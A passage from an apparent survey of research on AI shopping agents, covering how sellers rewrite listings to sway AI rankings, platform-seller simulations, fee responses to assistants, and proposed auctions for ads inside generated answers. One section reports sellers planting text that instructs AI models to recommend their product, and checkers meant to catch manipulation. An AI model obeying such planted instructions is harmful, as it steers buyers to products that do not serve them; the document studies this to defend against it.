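Evidence on sales is even weaker. Martinez describes a website that optimised some of its pages, after which visits to them from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold. Visits to its other pages grew 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. Martinez estimates that optimisation increased visits by a factor of 1.8, but a check using a false start date suggested that chance could explain the increase.

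Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to shopping in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands in obscure product categories and published six versions of each brand's product page on a public website. The versions had the same specifications and prices within 0.2% of a base price. One kept the original text, and the other five were each rewritten with a different GEO method. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini read the six pages on the site and ranked them. Claude and several other models ranked the same text without visiting the site.

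If rankings were random, each version would come first 16.7% of the time. The strongest method, which repeatedly revises text in response to AI rankings, did far better with three of the four systems below.

| System | Strongest rewrite ranked first | Original ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.3% | 2.5% |
| Grok | 67.5% | 0% |
| Gemini | 66.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude | 2.6% | 44.9% |

Claude ranked the strongest rewrite last on average, so text that raises a product's ranking with one agent can lower it with another. The gains also depended on how the links were ordered. With equal prices and shuffled links, Gemini ranked the strongest rewrite first for 82.5% of brands, compared with only 23.8% and 28.8% under two fixed orders of the same links.

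These figures probably overstate what a real shoe brand could achieve. The brands had no reputation, and the researchers told the systems to use only the six pages. The methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest seller cannot do, and the strongest method had received feedback from ChatGPT's rankings before the final test. Still, the results show that wording can decide a ranking when the products are otherwise the same.

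### Planted text and ways to discount it

Some sellers go further and plant text that instructs the AI model to prefer their product. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), such text raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, according to Martinez. When several sellers planted text at once, they all received fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, choosing among competing information sources, chose a neutral one or none. The sellers in that experiment were therefore worse off than the two shops, whose tailoring cost money but left total orders unchanged.

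*E-GEO* (2025), a test environment for online shopping, found that with a simple defence, AI rankers rewarded better content rather than manipulation. The successful rewrites of product listings kept the facts intact, gave concrete details and made products easier to compare. If this holds in real shops, the $100 that each shop spends at least gives shoppers clearer listings. The test left out paid placement and price changes, which real sellers would also use.

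Kong and colleagues tested a narrower defence, an automated checker that compared the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. It flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 from a method that adds statistics. One of these contained an unsupported "18% improvement in heat retention". Moving flagged products to the bottom of the list removed all of the statistics method's first places. But the checker flagged only one description from the strongest method, whose share of first places on ChatGPT rose from 82.5% to 86.3%. The checker could not detect persuasive wording, and it did not examine the reviews.

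Better information and manipulation reach the agent in the same form, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models this problem as a repeated game in which sellers can adapt directly to a platform's rules, but the platform has to infer whether a rewrite reflects real quality. Martinez suggests judging a rewrite by whether its facts remain true, whether its statistics and reviews are genuine, whether it contains hidden commands, and whether it discloses its commercial purpose. Martinez warns that a strict filter could penalise small sellers who are only describing their products.

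### When the marketplace learns too

Sellers write the listings, but the marketplace decides which ones the agent sees first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates both sides adapting at once. Six sellers offer products of different quality, and the best product costs the most but is also the best value. The platform chooses how much sellers' bids count in its ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to show a decoy, an extra option that makes a chosen product look better. Each seller chooses a bid and how heavily to manipulate its description. The agent buys according to a score:

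score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias.

The bias term adds 1.30 for first place, 1.20 for a badge and up to 1.50 for a manipulated description, based on effect sizes from studies such as ACES. The combined effect of quality and price differs by only about 0.05 between the best and worst products.

The platform and sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that favours the actions that have worked best so far. They never communicate. Each of the 100 simulations runs for 20,000 rounds. The buyer's gain is the quality of the product bought minus its price.

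| Who adapts | Buyer's gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with products ranked by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the separate effects added up, the loss when both adapt would be 17.4%, less than half the actual figure. Manipulated descriptions work best in prominent positions. When the platform ranks by quality, the best sellers hold those positions, so manipulation mostly helps good products. When bids decide the ranking, sellers of poor products can buy those positions, and the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

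The paper calls this collusion "vertical" because the platform and sellers operate at different levels of the market, and "tacit" because they make no agreement. Competition authorities usually need evidence of coordination, but here each company just maximises its own profit.

The result depends on an extreme ranking rule. In a further test with the platform's rule held fixed, sellers' adaptation still helped buyers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking weight, and harmed them only when the ranking used bids alone. The paper tested no weight in between. Google's and Amazon's advertising auctions also weigh relevance, so sellers' adaptation may not harm buyers there.

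In the simulation, prices also stay fixed and the agent never improves, although newer models made fewer mistakes in the simulated shops. Manipulation costs the sellers nothing, so the simulation cannot show them abandoning it when it becomes unprofitable.

In the baseline, shown in the table's first row, buyers do well partly because the platform puts the best product first and the agent is biased towards first place. With the paper's weights, an agent with no biases would choose almost at random, and the buyer would gain only about 0.14, less than when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent. Removing an agent's biases would therefore not be enough to protect buyers unless the agent also gave quality more weight.

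The paper proposes making platforms liable for designs that exploit agents, setting minimum standards for agents' resistance to manipulation, and requiring sites to disclose when they show agents different content than they show people. It also suggests barring any one company from running a marketplace, setting its rankings and controlling an affiliated shopping agent at once, as Amazon does. The simulation supports a milder rule, that rankings must always take quality into account. Asking buyers to check their agent's choices helps less, as the loss was still 15.1% when buyers overrode half of those choices.

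### Who keeps the savings

Sellers can also respond by changing their fees. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies advertised about $70 a day, less than their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which customers could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was an add-on of up to $12, which customers or their assistants could avoid by cancelling online before a deadline. Half the customers received an assistant, and a tenth never had one and served as a comparison.

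Customers cancelled the add-on in time on 36% of rentals without help, 93% with an assistant that could only give advice, and 97% with an assistant that could act for them.

In 30 simulated markets, AI-assisted customers spent $13.70 less per rental day if car rental companies kept their terms unchanged. Once the companies adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. They charged lower fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered a little over half of the lost fee income. About $5 of the remaining saving came from cheaper rentals. The other $3.70 came from customers who would otherwise have failed to book a car and spent $120 on taxis.

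Economic theory suggests that customers without assistants should be worse off when other customers have them. Fees help fund low advertised prices, so if assistants let half the customers avoid a fee, companies raise the advertised price for everyone, including those who still pay the fee. In a simpler version of the market, with fixed rules in place of language models, the predicted extra cost to unassisted customers was $3.60 per day. With language models, the extra cost was $0.40, indistinguishable from zero, because the companies gave up much of their fee income from all customers.

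That reassuring result depends heavily on how the companies behave. Unassisted customers bore a cost of $1.71 in the first ten markets and saved a small amount in the next twenty. When language-model companies faced simple rule-based customers who did not read the terms, the companies kept their fees and the cost rose to $5.60. When a different family of models played every role, unassisted customers saved $4.70. When Huang and Xiao told the companies that a pricing tool would set the fees, the share of offers without fees rose from 19% to 89%.

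Companies can also block the assistant. Requiring customers to cancel by phone cut the success rate of assisted cancellations to 13% at most.

The simulated customers opened the rental terms on 82.5% of days, while in tracking studies at most 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. Real companies may therefore profit more by continuing to charge fees to people without assistants.

### Shortlisting or choosing

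AI assistants that leave the final choice to the buyer affect prices differently from agents that choose for the buyer. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* compares assistants and agents in a market with a premium, a mid-range and a basic product. The platform hosts two of these products, and the AI can also find the third elsewhere. The assistant shows each buyer the two products that suit that buyer best, while the agent picks the best one. Buyers who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out.

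If the platform hosts the premium and basic products, adding an assistant lowers the prices of both, because the middling product becomes a closer competitor to each. If it hosts the premium and middling products, the assistant can raise both prices. Suppose 60 demanding buyers would pay $45 for the middling shoes and 40 thrifty ones would pay $25. Charging $45 earns $2,700, while charging $25 earns $2,500 from all 100 buyers. The seller therefore keeps the higher price and gives up the thrifty buyers, even though more buyers see the shoes.

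An agent that chooses directly can also raise prices. Buyers who compare products themselves may undervalue differences in quality, which holds prices down. The agent takes full account of those differences, so sellers of better products can charge more for them.

The paper also describes an "alignment paradox", in which an accurate shortlist leaves a buyer worse off. These invented numbers show how it works.

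| Shoes | Worth to the buyer | Price before the assistant | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $100 | $62 | $60 |
| Middling | $80 | Not on the platform | $45 |
| Basic | $40 | $30 | $28 |

Without the assistant, the buyer compares the premium pair with the basic pair, sees a large gap in quality, buys the premium pair and gains $38. The assistant correctly shortlists the premium and middling pairs, which are close in quality, so the price difference stands out. If the buyer then gives quality only 70% of its true weight, the middling pair looks slightly better. The buyer takes it and gains $35, although the premium pair is on the list and now costs less. An agent that chose for the buyer would have picked the premium pair, for a gain of $40.

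### A recommender that is biased in the buyer's favour

A recommender can serve buyers better by sometimes giving them bad advice. Ichihashi and Smolin (2023), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, work out the recommendation rule that maximizes the buyer's gain. The buyer learns about the product only through the recommender, which observes how much the product is worth to that buyer. The seller knows the rule and sets its price accordingly.

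Suppose a pair of shoes costs the seller $20, and the amounts that buyers think it is worth are spread evenly from $0 to $100. An honest recommender suggests the shoes to each buyer who values them at their price or more. Each $1 increase in price loses the seller 1% of all buyers, so its most profitable price is $60.

With the biased recommender, the seller loses 4% of all buyers for each dollar it adds to the price. At prices between $25 and $50, the recommender suggests the shoes only if their value to the buyer is at least $100 less than four times the price. It never suggests them above $50. The seller's best price falls to $35, where the recommender suggests the shoes only to buyers who value them at $40 or more.

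| | Honest recommender | Biased recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $35 |
| Share of buyers who get the recommendation | 40% | 60% |
| Seller's profit per potential buyer | $16 | $9 |
| Average gain per potential buyer | $8 | $21 |

The biased rule is designed to make some mistakes. When the price is $35, it hides the shoes from someone who values them at $38. If a seller with a cost of $10 charges $30, it suggests the shoes even to someone who values them at $25 and loses $5 by buying them. Sellers with costs above $50 sell nothing. Even so, averaged over sellers whose costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the buyer's gain doubles from $4.17 to $8.33, while the seller's profit halves.

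Such a rule also helps when a buyer's agent reveals how much its customer would pay, a problem that Alavi and Nozari found. If the seller learns this amount and the recommender adjusts its rule, prices vary more between buyers, but the average price and the buyers' total gain stay the same. Under an honest rule, a seller that knew exactly what each buyer would pay could take the whole gain.

This works only if the recommender keeps to its rule. Once the seller has charged $35, hiding the shoes from the buyer who values them at $38 helps nobody, and that buyer would want an exception. If buyers could count on exceptions, the seller would have less reason to cut its price. The scheme is also weaker when buyers can find the product themselves. A provider would also struggle to explain to customers why its agent sometimes recommends a bad purchase.

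### Why the models disagree

| Model | What sellers can change | How the AI chooses | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* | Listings and bids | With fixed biases | Harmful when bids alone decide the ranking |
| Huang and Xiao | Prices, fees and obstacles | For its customer | Gains for the assisted, mixed results for others |
| *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* | Prices | Accurately, by each buyer's preferences | Depends on the platform's range and the type of AI |
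| Ichihashi and Smolin | Prices | By a rule designed for the buyer | Gains on average |

In all four models, testing an agent against today's listings and prices gives a misleading picture of what it does for buyers. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia's marketplace is another example, because a ranking that looked fair still led to high prices.

The largest difference is that the bias in the simulation of vertical collusion is a defect that others exploit, whereas in Ichihashi and Smolin's model it is a commitment that disciplines the seller's pricing. In both cases, an auditor would see an agent pass over a good product. Ichihashi and Smolin also show that a recommender designed for the seller suggests the product so widely that buyers who follow its advice only break even on average. Auditors would therefore need to examine how sellers' prices respond to the recommendation rule as well as the recommendations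 themselves.

The survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses a related model in which an agent's mistakes lower prices enough to leave buyers better off overall. It also warns that if agents share a systematic bias, prices may stop reflecting what people want. None of the four models in the table combines manipulated listings with changing prices. A seller whose tailored listing persuades the agent to choose its product could also charge more, so the simulation of vertical collusion may understate the harm in that respect.

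### Someone to set the rules

Both shops in the opening example would prefer that neither tailored its listing, but neither can bring that about alone. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that such situations need a mediator, a party that shapes the rules under which companies design their agents. In their example, two companies use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses a strong or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool for checking market prices, which improves its bargaining position.

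| Outcome | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Mediator bans the tool: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both companies would do better with strong models and no tool, but each gains by deviating. Banning the tool raises the total by 0.67, though it leaves the second company slightly worse off.

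A mediator can also pay or charge companies for choosing certain designs, recommend a coordinated choice to each company, or decide what information to share with them. Coordination is useful for choosing a checkout protocol, because shops and agent providers lose business if they adopt incompatible ones, even if each has a favourite.

Payments are harder to use against manipulation. Madmon and Tennenholtz show that a mediator can sometimes guide companies to a good outcome by promising a payment that it never has to make. This works when no company would gain by being the only one to depart from that outcome. In the two-shop game, each shop would gain by tailoring its text while the other abstained, so a marketplace would have to pay each shop more than $100 a month to abstain, or fine each one more than $100 for tailoring. Neither shop would pay the fine if both obeyed, but the marketplace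 would have to recognise tailored text, and Kong and colleagues' checker mostly failed to recognise text produced with the strongest method.

Madmon and Tennenholtz take seriously the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a badly designed rule could do more harm than good. They want research into when mediation is justified. They also acknowledge that mediation can hurt people outside the game and suggest including them in the model.

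That matters a great deal in shopping, where the marketplace is the obvious mediator and the companies in the game may all be sellers. A rule that stopped shops undercutting each other would raise the sellers' total profit at buyers' expense. Even the ban in the example would be a bad rule for a shopping agent, because checking market prices is one of the main reasons to use one.

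## Proposed auctions for advertising inside generated answers

An agent provider that sells advertising sets the rules for its advertisers, much as a marketplace does for its sellers. OpenAI sells ad space below ChatGPT's answers. Researchers, many of them at Google and Alibaba, have proposed auctions that would put ads inside the answer or let bids shape its wording. Most of these designs try to encourage honest bidding without making the answer much worse. Tests so far rely almost entirely on simulated users and invented bids.

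### Why keyword auctions don't carry over

In a generalized second-price (GSP) auction, where each winner pays roughly the next bid, all advertisers rank the positions in the same order. Advertisers in a generated answer don't share a ranking because, as Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, the chance of a click depends on the text around the ad. In an answer about running shoes, a shoe brand would rather appear beside the comparison of models, and a courier beside the note on delivery. The platform therefore has to match ads to passages, which sorting by bid does not do.

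Ads also take clicks from the ads that follow them. *Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three passages and room for two ads. Brand B can appear only in the first passage, A only in the second and C only in the third. Readers who reach an ad click on B 30% of the time, on A 80% and on C 90%, and they stop at their first click. B bids 2 per click and C bids 1. Under one natural rule for choosing the pair, a bid of 1.07 from A puts A and C in the answer, and 80% of readers click on A. If A bids 1.08, the rule picks B and A instead. B comes first and takes 30% of the readers, so only 56% click on A. Because a higher bid can reduce A's clicks, no payment rule can make honest bidding A's best choice.

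Pricing is harder too, because a language model gives a different answer each time it runs. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a food court whose restaurants pay to influence an assistant's recommendations. The platform assigns each restaurant a promotion strength, from 0, which leaves it out, to a maximum that produces highly promotional language. With five restaurants and four possible strengths, there are 1,024 combinations, and estimating the value of each one takes many sample answers. Under VCG, where each winner pays the loss its presence causes the others, the platform must also find the best combination without each restaurant in turn, which takes up to five more searches.

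Users expect a reply in under a second, so the paper runs the search offline, once an hour or once a day. It screens combinations by the opening part of their answers and reuses samples from the main search to estimate the payments. With these shortcuts, honest bidding is only approximately the best strategy.

### The designs of 2024

Several papers from 2024 propose auctions that differ mainly in how much text each one covers. Duetting and colleagues auction every token (a word or part of one). Each advertiser has its own language model, and the advertiser's bid determines how strongly that model influences the next token. Hajiaghayi and colleagues hold an auction for each segment, such as a sentence, and pick the ad by relevance and bid. Dubey and colleagues have a model summarise several ads and sell prominence within the summary. *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024) starts from an answer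 written without regard to money and counts the user's benefit as well as the advertiser's. It proves that the winning answer may still not be the best one for the user.

Han and Dai (2026) object in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* that control over single tokens does not ensure coherent text, and that segment auctions fill the answer with sponsored material whether or not it fits. In one test of a segment auction, a question about what to visit in Hawaii produced a sentence promoting skin care.

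### Matching ads to passages

Balseiro and colleagues have advertisers bid for clicks, as on a search page. The platform estimates how often readers would click on each ad in each passage if it were the only one. It then chooses the ads, the passages and the order of the passages to maximise the sum of each ad's bid times its chance of a click, and it charges VCG prices.

The result depends on how people read the ads. Suppose two ads would each get a click from half of readers if shown alone. In one standard model, readers look at all the ads and pick at most one, so each ad gets a click from a third of them. The auction can then find the best arrangement exactly and quickly. In the other model, readers go from top to bottom and stop at the first click, so the first ad gets 50% and the second 25%. The paper gives two methods for this case. One guarantees roughly a quarter of the best possible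 value, but an advertiser who bids more may get fewer clicks. The other avoids that problem, but its guarantee weakens as the number of passages grows. Whether one method could avoid both problems remained an open question in the paper.

*Truthful by Omission* shows that it can, even when the platform fixes the answer and its order before anyone bids. The method, called click thinning, sometimes leaves out an ad it has selected, and does so more often for ads near the top. In the example with two ads, it shows the first half the time and the second two-thirds of the time. The first then gets a click from 25% of readers (0.5 × 0.5). The other 75% read on, and the second also gets 25% (0.75 × 2/3 × 0.5). In general,

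chance of a click = the ad's click rate when shown alone ÷ (1 + the sum of those rates for all selected ads).

The order no longer appears in the formula, so a higher bid can never reduce an advertiser's clicks by letting a rival in ahead of it. The platform picks the matching with the highest total and charges only for clicks. Honest bidding is each advertiser's best strategy on average, and advertisers together get at least half of the best possible value. No rule that keeps the order fixed can guarantee more than half in every case. In simulations with four advertisers and four passages, a refined version averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible value when the answer could hold several ads.

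The method assumes that the platform knows the click rates and that leaving one ad out does not change how readers react to the others. A platform could test the second assumption because the method already leaves ads out at random.

### Bidding on subjects

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that advertisers bid in advance on broad subjects, called genres, such as airlines or food. Few advertisers could put a price on every sentence an assistant might write, and bidding on individual answers could also show them users' private questions. The assistant first writes its answer without ads. The platform then estimates which genre a reader has in mind at each break in the text and inserts ready-made, labelled ads without changing the sentences around them.

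Suppose that after a passage on cushioning, the platform estimates a 70% chance that the reader is thinking about footwear and a 30% chance of sports clothing. A shoe shop bids $1.00 for footwear and $0.20 for clothing, so the ad slot is worth $0.76 to it (0.7 × $1.00 + 0.3 × $0.20). A clothing brand bids $0.10 for footwear and $2.00 for clothing, so the slot is worth $0.67 to it. With one slot for sale under VCG, the shoe shop wins and pays $0.67.

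Honest bidding is only approximately best here, because a genre is a crude guide to what a reader wants. An airline that sells cheap tickets values a family on a budget more than a business traveller, but it can make only one bid for airlines. The most an advertiser can gain by bidding dishonestly is

2 × (error in the genre values + error in the platform's estimates) × the highest possible value.

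If the errors are 5% and 10% and the highest value is $2, the limit is $0.60, almost as much as the shoe shop pays. The guarantee is therefore weak unless both errors are small.

With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 possible places, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. The platform can use a language model to estimate how well a genre fits a passage. GPT-5's scores matched the average rating of 36 people more closely than 29 of those people's own ratings did.

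The rules require the platform to insert a fixed number of ads, even if none fits. Users may not want any ads. The same researchers surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and 65% called ads in AI answers unacceptable, while 4% called them acceptable.

### Letting bids shape the text

Other designs let the ads change the answer itself. In *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall trains the language model to act as the auctioneer. The model receives the question, a profile of the user, and all the candidate ads with their bids, then writes an answer that features some of the products.

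During training, the model writes several answers to each question. A second model predicts how many clicks each ad would get in each answer. An answer's score is the sum, over all its ads, of bid times predicted clicks, minus a penalty for too many ads or formatting mistakes. Training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers but penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The team then collects new clicks, updates the predictor and repeats the process.

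Advertisers pay their own bid for each click. An honest price would require adding up all the answers the model could have written at every lower bid, which is too expensive. Advertisers that want the most profit therefore bid below their value:

best bid = value − β × (average click rate ÷ variance of the click rate),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose a click is worth 60 to an advertiser and β is 10. At the bid it settles on, half of the possible answers feature its product so well that everyone clicks, and the rest leave it out. The average is then 0.5 and the variance 0.25, so it bids 60 − 20 = 40. Advertisers that instead want as many clicks as possible at a fixed return on spending do best to bid their value divided by that return. Both results hold for a perfectly trained model, which the team's model only approximates.

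In simulations with 100 real ads, this auction earned 60% more per question than MOSAIC, an earlier method that generates several complete answers and chooses among them by lottery. It also inserted fewer ads, 2.4 per answer instead of 3.3. But a language model simulated the users, and it clicked on 76% of the ads, far more than real people would.

The prices are more worrying. The researchers drew the bids at random, from 1 to 100 in training, so the bids were unrelated to the products. Yet the average price of a click in the tests was 92, because the model had learned to feature products whose bids happened to be near the maximum.

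*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to auctioning each token. Suppose a trail-shoe brand and a road-shoe brand start with equal chances of winning. At each step, the system draws a brand according to their current chances and takes the next token from a version of the model tuned to that brand. If that token is "trails", which the trail brand's version would choose 60% of the time and the road brand's 20%, the trail brand's chance rises to 75%. At the end, the system draws the winner according to the final chances. The winner gets a link, and only the winner pays.

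In theory, an advertiser does best by reporting its values honestly at every point in the answer, whatever text has come before. But no advertiser could value every possible next word, so the platform's own model reports the values for it. Advertisers would have to trust the platform to estimate those values honestly, and the allegations about Amazon's soft reserves suggest why they might not.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes auctioning the right to amplify particular units inside the language model. Stronger amplification makes the brand more prominent in the answer, and a separate neural network sets the price of each level. *LERA* (2026) proposes placing a single ad and using the language model to judge which candidate fits the question.

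### A reserve price based on the answer's worth

None of the auctions described in detail so far gives the ad-free text a value of its own. Han and Dai do. They build the answer sentence by sentence, and each sentence can draw on an ad or on organic material such as an encyclopedia entry. Each source has a relevance score. An ad contributes its relevance times its bid, and the organic material contributes an amount that the platform sets. An ad may enter only if it contributes at least as much as the organic material. This works as a reserve price:

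lowest bid allowed = worth of the organic material ÷ relevance of the ad.

In the Hawaii test, the organic material had a relevance of 0.80, and the researchers valued it at 2 × 0.80^0.8, or 1.67. The table applies the rule to the first sentence.

| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Relevance × bid | Lowest bid allowed | Enters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing Airlines | 0.62 | 3 | 1.86 | 2.70 | Yes |
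| TropicStay | 0.67 | 3 | 2.01 | 2.50 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | 2 | 1.22 | 2.74 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | 2 | 0.98 | 3.41 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 0.59 | 2.84 | No |

The system then picks one of the remaining sources at random, with odds weighted by relevance and contribution. With the paper's settings, the organic material has about a 35% chance of supplying the first sentence, SunWing 30% and TropicStay 35%. Under the payment formula, an advertiser's best strategy is to bid honestly, and the price falls between its reserve and its bid. SunWing would pay about 2.71 per click, barely above its reserve.

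Over 100 runs, this design earned 1.64 per ad, compared with 1.13 for the segment auction of Hajiaghayi and colleagues, and its answers were closer to an answer without ads. But it showed an average of 2.15 ads in three sentences instead of 3. Multiplying the two averages gives about 3.5 per answer, compared with 3.4 for the segment auction. Han and Dai also tested a version that never repeats an ad and one that fills all three sentences with a single auction. By the same calculation, these earned about 2.7 and 2.1 per answer, less than the 3.2 and 2.6 of the designs they were compared with, so a provider that cared only about revenue would probably not choose either of them.

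Even the design presented as preserving quality put ads in about two of every three sentences. The reserve also doesn't ban irrelevant ads, since NovaSkin could enter a travel answer by bidding 3.42. The researchers chose the number 2 in the formula for the organic material's worth, and the rule's strictness depends on it. If the number were 1, every advertiser except GridPower would enter, and if it were 4, none would.

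### Selling the question

An assistant often asks a question before it recommends anything, and a provider could also sell that question to advertisers. Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions were an early example. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) models a platform that can show a shopper one suggested reply and then one ad. The three researchers, who all work at Google, write that letting advertisers steer a conversation would require great care and that the paper does not describe Google's plans.

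In one example, a shopper asks about running shoes. One brand sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. The other sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30. There are four equally likely types of shopper.

| Shopper | Buys from trail brand | Buys from road brand |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced trail runner | 90% | 0% |
| Beginner trail runner | 30% | 0% |
| Experienced road runner | 0% | 40% |
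| Beginner road runner | 0% | 80% |

The platform can suggest "I am looking for trail running shoes" or "I am an experienced trail runner". Half of shoppers click the first, and showing them the trail brand's ad is worth $30 on average (60% of $50). The other half see the road brand's ad, worth $18, so the overall average is $24. Only a quarter click the second, and showing them the trail brand's ad is worth $45 on average. The rest see the road brand's ad, worth $12, so the overall average is $20.25, and the platform picks the first suggestion.

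Bhawalkar and colleagues show that one VCG auction can cover both the question and the ad, and that honest bidding is then each advertiser's best strategy. In this example, neither brand pays anything, because neither would do better if the other were absent. If the platform instead asked one of the questions and then ran a second-price auction for the ad, the first question would still earn it nothing, since only one brand wants each group of shoppers. The second would earn $3.75 on average, because both brands want the mixed group of shoppers who don't click. That group includes beginner trail runners, who would see an ad for road shoes. A provider that cares more about revenue than efficiency may therefore prefer the second question.

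The paper proves that holding separate auctions for the question and the ad, though apparently simpler, can give a result that is worse by any factor. In an example that fits its proof, there are 30 equally likely types of shopper. For each type, one brand values the ad at $1 and another at $0.99, and one brand is the runner-up for two types. A question that reveals the type lets the platform show the right ad, worth $1. But competition from the runner-up makes the winner pay $0.99 for the ad, so all the brands together would bid only one cent for that question. If the question reveals nothing, the brand that is the runner-up twice expects to gain about three cents, so it can outbid them. The platform then asks the useless question and shows an ad worth about ten cents on average.

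This model counts only advertisers' gains as welfare and treats the shopper as a source of information about which ad to show. *Selective Elicitation* found in an experiment that a loaded question can leave shoppers worse off even when the recommendation that follows is honest, and the auction would not detect this harm.

### What "quality" leaves out

The designs differ greatly in their mechanics, but none that counts the reader's interest does so directly.

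| Design | What advertisers bid on | What the winner pays | What represents the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balseiro and colleagues | A click | VCG price | Clicks |
| *Truthful by Omission* | A click | VCG-style price per click | Clicks |
| Xu and colleagues | Views in a genre | VCG price | How well the ad fits the text |
| Zhao and colleagues | A click | Its own bid | Few ads, correct format, closeness to the original model |
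| *Token-Level Advertising* | Each possible continuation | Price from a formula | Closeness to the original model |
| Han and Dai | A click | Between its reserve and its bid | Relevance and closeness to ad-free material |
| Bhawalkar and colleagues | A sale or click | VCG price | Advertisers' value |

Closeness to an ad-free answer is a poor measure of what a buyer gains. Suppose the ad-free answer recommends a $70 pair of shoes, and a sponsor's equally good pair costs $95. Replacing the name and price changes only a few words in a long answer, so the new answer is very close to the old one, but the shopper loses $25. An ad for an equally good $50 pair would change the same number of words and save the shopper $20, yet by this measure the two ads do about equal damage.

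Broader scores can also be misleading. *Token-Level Advertising* rates answers on relevance, fluency and other qualities, including how natural and unobtrusive the ads are. Its own design scores 66.5, while the original model's ad-free answers score about 53, the lowest in the test. This may be because answers without an ad cannot score well on how natural the ad is, in which case the score partly rewards a model for including ads.

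An auction that is truthful in the economists' sense lets advertisers bid what a placement is worth to them without guessing their rivals' bids. It doesn't make the ad or the answer true. In the earlier steering example, product A leaves the buyer $30 better off and product B $20. Suppose A's seller makes $5 on a sale, B's makes $8, and both are equally likely to sell. An auction that maximises advertisers' value picks B even when everyone bids honestly. That choice is efficient by the auction's own measure, but A is worth $35 to the buyer and seller together, and B $28.

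The evidence for these designs also depends heavily on language models as judges. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models by having them choose the better of two placements of an ad. When the researchers swapped their order, the models failed to change their answers to match in 31% of cases on average, and the most consistent model failed in 24%. This test covered only placement, so it does not show that the simulated clicks in *LLM-Auction* are wrong, but it is a reason to wait for results from real users.

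### The designers' reply

These auctions could accommodate a better measure. Han and Dai suggest learning the worth of organic material from users' behaviour and adding factual accuracy. Zhao and colleagues say their score could also take account of false claims and trust. The food-court paper already includes the user's satisfaction in the total that its auction maximises. In its example, a low strength produces a reply that mentions a Thai and a Sichuan restaurant, while a high strength produces one that calls the Thai restaurant the best choice and says the user will regret skipping it. The pushy reply may annoy the user, which lowers the total, so the auction can select the milder one.

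Supporters of these auctions could add that a written formula, if the provider published it, would be easier to inspect than a private decision about how to word answers. And if a free assistant has to carry ads, it is fairer to compare these auctions with other ways of advertising than with an ad-free assistant.

This is a strong reply to complaints about clumsy or irrelevant ads, but a weaker one to the concern that the recommended product may not be the right one. In the food-court design, a language model tuned on users' preferences plays the user and rates the reply. It can recognise pushy language but cannot judge how the food tastes. Subtle persuasion would probably score well, since most readers in the book experiment noticed no bias. A provider could instead rate replies by what happens after the purchase, such as returns, repeat orders or buyers' opinions a month later. None of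 these papers tests such a measure, and the provider would still decide how much weight to give it.

### Keeping the ads outside

The simplest alternative is to leave the answer unchanged and put a labelled ad after it, as ChatGPT does. Ai and colleagues compared this with other placements using 258 conversations. They kept the answer and the ad's message the same, put the ad in one of four places, and asked people which version they preferred, once with a "Sponsored" label and once without. The table shows each placement's share of overall preference, where 0.25 would mean no preference.

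| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People preferred an ad inside the answer only when it had no label, but EU and US law generally requires paid placements to be recognisable. When ads were labelled, placement after the answer ranked first for both overall preference and stated likelihood of clicking. Every version contained an ad and nobody actually clicked, so the study cannot show how much people would prefer an answer without ads or what advertisers would earn.

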